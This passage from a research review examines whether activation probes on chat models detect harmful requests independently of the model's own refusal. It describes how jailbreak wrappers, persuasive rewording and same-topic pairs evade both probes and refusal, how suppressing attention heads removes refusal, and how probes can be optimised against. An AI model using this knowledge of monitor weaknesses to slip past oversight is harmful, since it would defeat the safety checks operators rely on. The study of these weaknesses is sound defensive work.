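The labels in this study depend on the reply, so among harmful prompts they largely reflect whether the model complied. Training therefore favors a detector that uses the model's decision to comply or refuse. This dependence is useful because the detector learns to score harmful requests that the model answers higher than those it refuses. A probe trained on the harm of the request, by contrast, misses the answered requests if its score rises with refusal.

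A detector that reads compliance must also read harm, because the model complies with harmless requests too. If a jailbreak makes the request look harmless and the model has written only one word of its answer, the detector registers compliance but no harm, so it doesn't fire. The code attacks in *HARC* became partly visible at later tokens.

Sampling several replies to the same prompt can separate the model's decision to refuse from harmful content. For some harmful prompts, a model refuses in some attempts and complies in others. Comparing the probe's scores within each prompt holds the request constant, so any difference must come from the reply. A probe that mainly detects refusal will score the refusals higher, while one that detects harmful content will score the harmful answers higher, by a margin that grows as the reply goes on. Starting every reply with the same neutral words would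 show whether the early difference in scores depends on openings that reveal the model's decision.

The disagreement statistic needs an extra baseline at these positions. A text classifier that reads only the prompt always scores zero, because every model receives the same text. Replies differ from model to model, so a classifier that reads only the reply could score well above zero just by detecting which models refused. To show that a response probe's coupling comes from the model's internal states, a researcher would have to compare the probe with a text classifier that reads the same reply tokens.

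## Whether independent readings catch what refusal misses

If a model registers harm before it decides to refuse, a probe that reads the earlier stage should catch some of the harmful requests the model goes on to answer. Mishra and colleagues tested this prediction on their rewording set, where each request's wording suggests the wrong class. They held each of their 38 readers to the false-alarm rate of the monitored model's refusals. Under that limit, the readers independent of the model's decision did no better than refusal, and those that did better were following the decision.

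### Detection at the two prompt positions

For comparison, the researchers trained text classifiers on the same prompts as the probes. One used weighted word counts (TF-IDF), and two used sentence embeddings, in which a separate model converts each prompt into a vector that reflects its meaning. None of these classifiers uses the monitored model, so their disagreement statistic is zero by definition. The table gives medians over the 15 models, and its last column gives the number of models in which a detector was clearly better or clearly worse than refusal.

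| Detector | Examples per class | Reads | Harmful prompts caught | Disagreement statistic | Better / worse than refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% | – | – |
| Latent Guard | 100 | last instruction token | 22.5% | 0.05 | 0 / 12 |
| Linear probe | 2,000 | last instruction token | 31.5% | 0.09 | 1 / 1 |
| MLP probe | 2,000 | last instruction token | 36.0% | 0.09 | 2 / 2 |
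| Latent Guard | 100 | last template token | 43.9% | 0.42 | 12 / 0 |
| Linear probe | 2,000 | last template token | 30.1% | 0.12 | 1 / 7 |
| Word counts | 2,000 | text | 23.9% | 0 | 1 / 11 |
| Embedding, linear | 2,000 | text | 32.7% | 0 | 2 / 1 |
| Embedding, MLP | 2,000 | text | 34.9% | 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | text | 39.5% | 0 | 9 / 2 |

At the last instruction token, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the models refused. It also ranked prompts worse than the word-count classifier in every model, with a median AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.75. The probes with 2,000 examples per class tied with both refusal and the embedding classifiers, so the chat models' hidden states gave a probe no overall advantage over a general-purpose text embedding, even though some of the models had around 30 billion parameters. With 500 examples per class, the activation readers did slightly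 worse than the embedding classifiers.

Moving Latent Guard to the last template token, with the same 200 training prompts, nearly doubled its catch and raised its disagreement statistic from 0.05 to 0.42. The other readers followed the same pattern. Those with a statistic of 0.18 or less gained at most about 3 percentage points on refusal, those at 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points, and none fell in between. Across the 30 readers that the researchers had not built as refusal directions, the rank correlation between the statistic and the gain was 0.83. Part of that correlation reflects the difference between the two tokens, since it was 0.43 among readers at the last instruction token and 0.63 among those at the last template token.

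Coupling alone doesn't produce a gain. The probability that the reply opens with a refusal word had the highest disagreement statistic, 0.49, yet it caught 31.4% of the harmful prompts, slightly fewer than refusal itself caught. The readers that beat refusal must use more detailed information than the first word, such as how close the model came to refusing.

### Where the extra detections come from

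Mishra and colleagues give three reasons to think that the gain at the last template token comes from a better readout of the decision and not from a judgment of harm.

Probes built to find refusal do equally well. Four refusal directions at the last template token caught 40% to 45% of the harmful prompts. In a paired comparison, Latent Guard differed by only 0.3 percentage points from a direction computed following Arditi and colleagues. The close match is unsurprising because nearly all of Latent Guard's harmful training examples are requests the model refused.

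The researchers also doubt that the extra detections are real failures of the model. In their audit, only 13 of the 135 replies that the phrase search counted as answers gave harmful help. But the audit drew from all such replies, and the doubt is about those Latent Guard flagged. Of 12 flagged replies whose openings the researchers read, two were refusals in wording the phrase search missed, about half were hedged or sanitised, and three or four complied outright. The share that complied is higher than in the audit, although 12 openings can't establish a rate.

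The third reason comes from varying the amount of training data, and it is the most informative. If the state at the last template token mainly held a judgment of harm, more examples labelled by harm should improve a probe there. If it mainly held the decision, those labels should pull the probe away from the strongest signal. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Examples per class | Caught, last instruction token | Caught, last template token | Disagreement statistic, last template token |
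|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 40.3% | 0.25 |
| 500 | 36.6% | 35.8% | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 31.5% | 30.1% | 0.12 |

At the last template token, training the probe on more harm labels made it less coupled to refusal but also worse, with its median gain over refusal falling from about +8 percentage points to −2.5. Overfitting to the training prompts could also hurt a probe on reworded ones, whatever the state represents, but this explanation is less likely because the same extra data helped, though unevenly, at the last instruction token. Latent Guard, which uses class averages instead of learned weights, kept its gain of about 7 points even with 2,000 examples. The researchers attribute this to the contrast between refused and answered requests, which they say dominates the averages at this token whichever prompts go into them.

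With 2,000 examples per class, the linear probes at the two tokens had almost the same hit rate and similarly low coupling. The choice of token made a large difference only for detectors that had learned little about harm beyond what they could get from the model's own decision.

### Whether independence has to cost detection

Among these probes, the more independent ones detected less, probably because the signals they read had less training behind them. Developers use large sets of examples to train a model to refuse, and a probe that reads close to the refusal decision benefits from that training. A probe that reads elsewhere learns only from its own few hundred or few thousand examples.

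If this is right, a detector with much more training could be both independent and better than refusal. Two text classifiers in the study fit that description. Llama Guard 3 beat refusal in nine models and lost in two. Jev, a hosted classifier from TypeSafe, returns the probability that a prompt meets a written definition of harm. It caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts and beat refusal in all 15 models. It also caught 52% of the harmful prompts that the models answered, while the readers at the last template token caught 15% to 20%. Many of the reworded requests could therefore be recognised as harmful from their text. However, Jev requires an extra call to an outside service for every prompt, and TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's size or training data.

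A tie with refusal can also hide a useful probe, since an operator would run both. Take a model that refuses 32% of harmful prompts and a probe that catches 31.5%. If the probe catches 60% of the refused prompts, its hit rate on the answered ones is

(0.315 − 0.32 × 0.60) / 0.68 ≈ 0.18

This equals the median for Latent Guard at the last template token. If the probe catches only 45% of the refused prompts, the figure rises to 25%, and the probe becomes the better backup to refusal even though it catches fewer prompts in total. Its false alarms would probably also overlap less with the model's mistaken refusals, so running both would interrupt more harmless conversations.

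Mishra and colleagues report that Jev was the only detector whose hits were not concentrated on prompts the model already refused. The instruction-token probes' hits were therefore concentrated on refused prompts, but the totals don't show how strongly. In Karne's test, where models and human annotators judged whole replies, a linear probe at the instruction token caught about a fifth of the requests the model answered.

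### Alarming words and jailbreak wrappers

The independent probes did beat refusal on one kind of traffic. Some of the harmless prompts in the rewording set are everyday requests with an alarming word or two, and the rest are requests inside jailbreak wrappers. When the researchers set the thresholds on only one of these groups, the probes' gains over refusal changed sharply. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

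| Detector | Threshold from all harmless prompts | From jailbreak-style ones | From alarming ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | −10.2 | −13.8 | −2.2 |
| Latent Guard, last template token | +7.4 | +9.5 | +11.4 |
| Linear probe (2,000), last instruction token | −2.0 | −7.9 | +47.1 |
| Linear probe (2,000), last template token | −2.5 | −11.3 | +50.4 |
| Embedding, MLP | +1.2 | +0.8 | +3.4 |
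| Llama Guard 3 | +6.8 | +6.4 | +3.1 |

In a service whose harmless traffic contained alarming words but no jailbreak-style prompts, the linear probe would catch far more harmful requests than refusal with the same number of false alarms. Its disagreement statistic is low, so this gain doesn't come from copying the model. The training data helped, because many of the harmless examples came from benchmarks of alarming but innocent requests. But the embedding classifiers had the same examples and gained very little, so the model's activations must have made it easier to learn the difference between these requests and harmful ones.

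The gain comes with many false alarms on other kinds of requests. At the threshold set on alarming requests, the linear probe at the last instruction token flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, and the one at the last template token flagged 75%. The models refused about 4% of these requests. One of the wrongly flagged prompts asked about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, inside a fictitious message about a system upgrade. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because a typical model refused only about nine of the 236 alarming requests, and those few false alarms determine the threshold.

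The same problem can make a latent monitor look resistant to jailbreaks. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasively worded harmful requests that the models had answered, and 79% of those in jailbreak wrappers. It also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. An evaluation that used only plain prompts as its harmless examples would measure the high hit rates without detecting these false alarms.

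Wrapping both kinds of request in the same way avoids this. A detector that flags at random has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate that add up to 1. On a set wrapped this way, Latent Guard's rates at its published threshold added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model, so it was only slightly better than chance. The sum was 0.50 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.16 for Jev.

### Persuasive requests and a shared blind spot

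Combining all the harmful prompts also hides a difference between types of rewording. The models refused 65% of harmful requests with surface changes such as slang and misspellings, and most instruction-token readers caught fewer. The models refused only 4.7% of requests placed inside persuasive arguments, while the best instruction-token reader caught 26%. Even if that reader caught every persuasive request the models refused, it must also have caught at least (0.26 − 0.047) / 0.953, or about 22%, of those that the models did not refuse.

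Persuasion is also where activations clearly outperformed text embeddings. With 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe's AUROC on persuasive requests was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's, and the advantage was clear in all 15 models.

Of 750 persuasive requests, Llama-3-8B answered 366 that Latent Guard missed at both tokens and Llama Guard 3 also missed. The count was 411 for Gemma-3-12B and 568 for Qwen3-8B. In one case, Gemma explained how people fabricate invoices after the user presented the question as fraud prevention. The linear probe also missed that request. Latent Guard at the last instruction token and Llama Guard 3 can evidently miss hundreds of the same prompts even though their scores are nearly unrelated.

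These counts don't measure how many users received dangerous help. In the audit, only four of the 45 persuasive requests counted as answered had led to harmful help. Llama Guard 3 still ranked persuasive requests well, so a looser threshold would have reduced the overlap.

### How far the refusal labels limit the result

The phrase search also counted some replies as refusals when they weren't. Of 129 audited replies that it classified as refusals, 101 were correct. Most of the errors involved persuasive requests, where only 17 of 39 replies were refusals and many of the rest apologised and then gave partial help. Better labels would therefore remove some refusals and add others. Mishra and colleagues expect the overall refusal rate on harmful prompts to rise, which would make the independent probes look worse by comparison.

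A more serious problem for an operator is that the study can't isolate the failures that matter most. If about a tenth of the answered prompts led to harmful help, as in the audit, a probe's hit rate on all the answered prompts is weak evidence of its hit rate on that tenth. A probe might score the harmful answers higher or lower than the evasive ones.

The researchers name four findings that would overturn their interpretation, all of which require judging the full replies:

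- A probe trained on harm labels beats the refusal readers at the last template token.
- The answered prompts that readers flag at that token turn out to have received full compliance.
- Part of the signal at that token still tracks harm after the researchers use judged labels and control for how many other models refuse the prompt.
- A monitor at the last instruction token beats refusal.

The study tested readers only at two single tokens. It did not test the template tokens between them, probes that pool or weight many prompt tokens, or probes that read the response. Every reader could therefore have missed a judgment of harm spread over several tokens. Karne's attention probe covers part of this gap, and it did barely better than the linear probe on the requests that the model answered.

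### Evidence that a harm signal survives jailbreaks

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measured how much each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step, adds to the refusal direction. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, successful jailbreaks weakened the contribution of one group of heads and strengthened that of another. Suppressing eight heads from the first group made Llama-3-8B comply with 95% of harmful requests that it normally refused. The model can therefore stop refusing while part of the signal remains.

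These findings give little support to reading earlier layers. More than 60% of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened ones were mostly in layers 5 to 12. The signal that survived in the layers above was also weaker, with average activation along the refusal direction 28% lower under attack than on the plain requests in Llama-3-8B and 44% lower in Llama-2-7B.

It is also unclear how much of the surviving signal reflects harm. When Yin and colleagues traced each head's output to individual tokens, the harmful request contributed about equally to the two groups of heads. The difference came from the jailbreak template's text, which lowered the output of the first group by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the second by a similar amount. A detector that uses the second group may therefore be partly detecting the template.

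The analysis of heads uses a small and highly selected sample. From about 10,000 attacks, the researchers kept only cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. This left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B, 176 for Llama-3-8B and 40 for Llama-3-70B.

Their detector projects the heads' outputs onto the refusal direction, averages the highest scores and compares the result with a threshold. The researchers tested it on ten benchmarks rather than on this sample, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. For Llama-3-8B, the weighted average was 0.80 for the model's own refusals and 0.89 for the detector. For Qwen-7B, it was 0.51 for refusals and 0.86 for the detector.

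They did not compare the detector with refusal at a matched false-alarm rate. They chose the detector's threshold to maximise F1 on a validation set, so it may have flagged more harmless prompts than the model refused. Extra false alarms can't explain all the results, though. On one balanced set of attacks, the detector for Gemma-2B scored 0.976, compared with 0.270 for refusal. With a score that high, the detector can have flagged at most about 5% of the harmless prompts.

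How much a high score shows then depends mainly on the harmless prompts. If they are plain while the harmful ones use attack templates, a probe can score high just by recognising the templates. WildJailbreak includes both harmful and harmless disguised requests, so a balanced test built from those would be stronger evidence. On that benchmark, the score for Qwen-7B rose from 0.48 to 0.91.

Yin and colleagues' test of Llama-3-8B on alarming but harmless requests is the closest thing to a matched comparison. Their detector wrongly flagged 58% of the requests, while the model refused 67%, and the detector had a slightly higher F1 score. This agrees with Mishra and colleagues' finding that activations can help with alarming wording. The studies also agree that readings of the refusal direction can outperform refusal itself. Yin and colleagues don't report hit rates separately for refused and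 answered requests, so their results don't establish that the detector is independent of the model's decision to refuse.

### Failures that don't depend on refusal

A probe that is independent of refusal may fail the way a text classifier does. The differences it learned between harmful and harmless prompts may be absent or misleading in prompts from another source, a problem called distribution shift.

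Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last layer at the last token, each on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B caught only 29% and 42% after training on one harmful dataset, and 8% and 15% after training on another. The probes for the 70-billion-parameter version did worse. These hit rates use a fixed threshold, so some of the drop may come from where the threshold was set rather than from how the probes rank prompts.

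Coupling to refusal doesn't explain these misses. Probes on base models, which have had no safety training, caught 33% to 47% of one unfamiliar set, and probes on their chat versions caught 34% to 43%. Changing the layer didn't eliminate the misses either. On the same set, hit rates were 23% to 33% at the first layer, 32% to 46% in the middle and 34% to 43% at the last.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the dangerous content of harmful requests with something innocent, such as a bomb with bread, and kept the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these innocent requests, but classified 83% to 100% correctly once the researchers rephrased them. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the alarming but harmless prompts in XSTest. They evidently relied on sentence patterns and alarming words. A simple classifier using short word sequences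 did nearly as well on familiar data, with most accuracies above 95%.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. A probe can therefore miss plainly harmful requests that the model itself classifies as unsafe when asked.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested a different kind of shift, using pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might come from an analyst studying a malicious program after an attack, and the other from someone who wants to adapt the program for use. The probe takes the highest value of each vector component across the request's tokens and projects the result onto a difference of means. It uses no chat template, so it reads none of the tokens where refusal seems to form. Schwarz fitted the probe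 on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests, set the threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones, and applied it unchanged to 70 pairs.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, same-topic pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal modified | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, refusal modified | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
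| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

Others had altered the first two models to weaken refusal, and the probes on these models failed in the same way as the rest. The probes seem to have detected dangerous topics. At the same thresholds, they flagged most legitimate requests on a dangerous subject, but at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, whose alarming words mostly appear in innocent contexts. Word and character classifiers did even worse on the pairs, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57, so the activations did help somewhat.

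Other probes made the opposite error, missing many harmful requests. Schwarz trained logistic, radial-basis and small neural-network classifiers on the same broad data. The classifiers flagged at most 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

Training on the pairs themselves largely solved the problem for the three models tested. AUROC was at least 0.98 on held-out pairs and between 0.93 and 0.98 on two other collections of pairs. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the probe hadn't learned to use it from the broad training data. Text classifiers trained on the same pairs reached 0.91 to 0.96, so the wording also carried much of the distinction.

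Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, compared a difference-of-means probe on a small Llama model with a word-count classifier. They used 11 datasets on safety, regulation and professional advice, testing both detectors on each dataset after training them on the other ten. Both averaged an AUROC of 0.728, but their scores differed widely on some datasets. The probe scored 0.78 on regulatory cases, where word counts scored 0.52, but 0.55 on legal questions, where word counts scored 0.87. When the researchers left out all the safety datasets or all the compliance datasets, the probe fell to about chance on the omitted group.

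Distribution shift happens unintentionally, but attackers can also lower a probe's score by optimising against it. In Sadhu and colleagues' tests, such an attack removed the benefit of using the probe to choose among a model's replies.

### Asking the model to classify the request first

Models classify requests well when asked to, so a probe might work better if it reads the model just after such an instruction. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested this on three open models. They added a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. As in *Latent Undertow*, they read the state at the end of the added text and discarded that text before the model replied.

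The probes were trained on 12 datasets and tested on the thirteenth, with each dataset held out in turn. AUROC on the nine datasets with malicious prompts rose by an average of 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, where the original probe was already near its ceiling. The largest gains came where the original probe had been weakest. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, AUROC for Llama rose from 81 to 91.

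Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". In Llama, an unrelated sentence or an instruction to read carefully had almost no effect on average. The request to sort the input therefore seems to matter more than the stated criterion, although naming the real classes improved hit rates when few false alarms were allowed. Probes that combine many tokens also improved in 110 of 120 comparisons.

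Gaining a few points of AUROC won't close the gaps that Wang and colleagues and Schwarz found. David and Fomin measured only detection, so the added instruction's effect on the coupling between probe and refusal is unknown. The instruction comes after the request, where the hidden state can reflect the model's judgment of harm, its plan for the reply, or both. Comparing the disagreement statistic with and without the instruction would show whether the improved probe had become more dependent on refusal.
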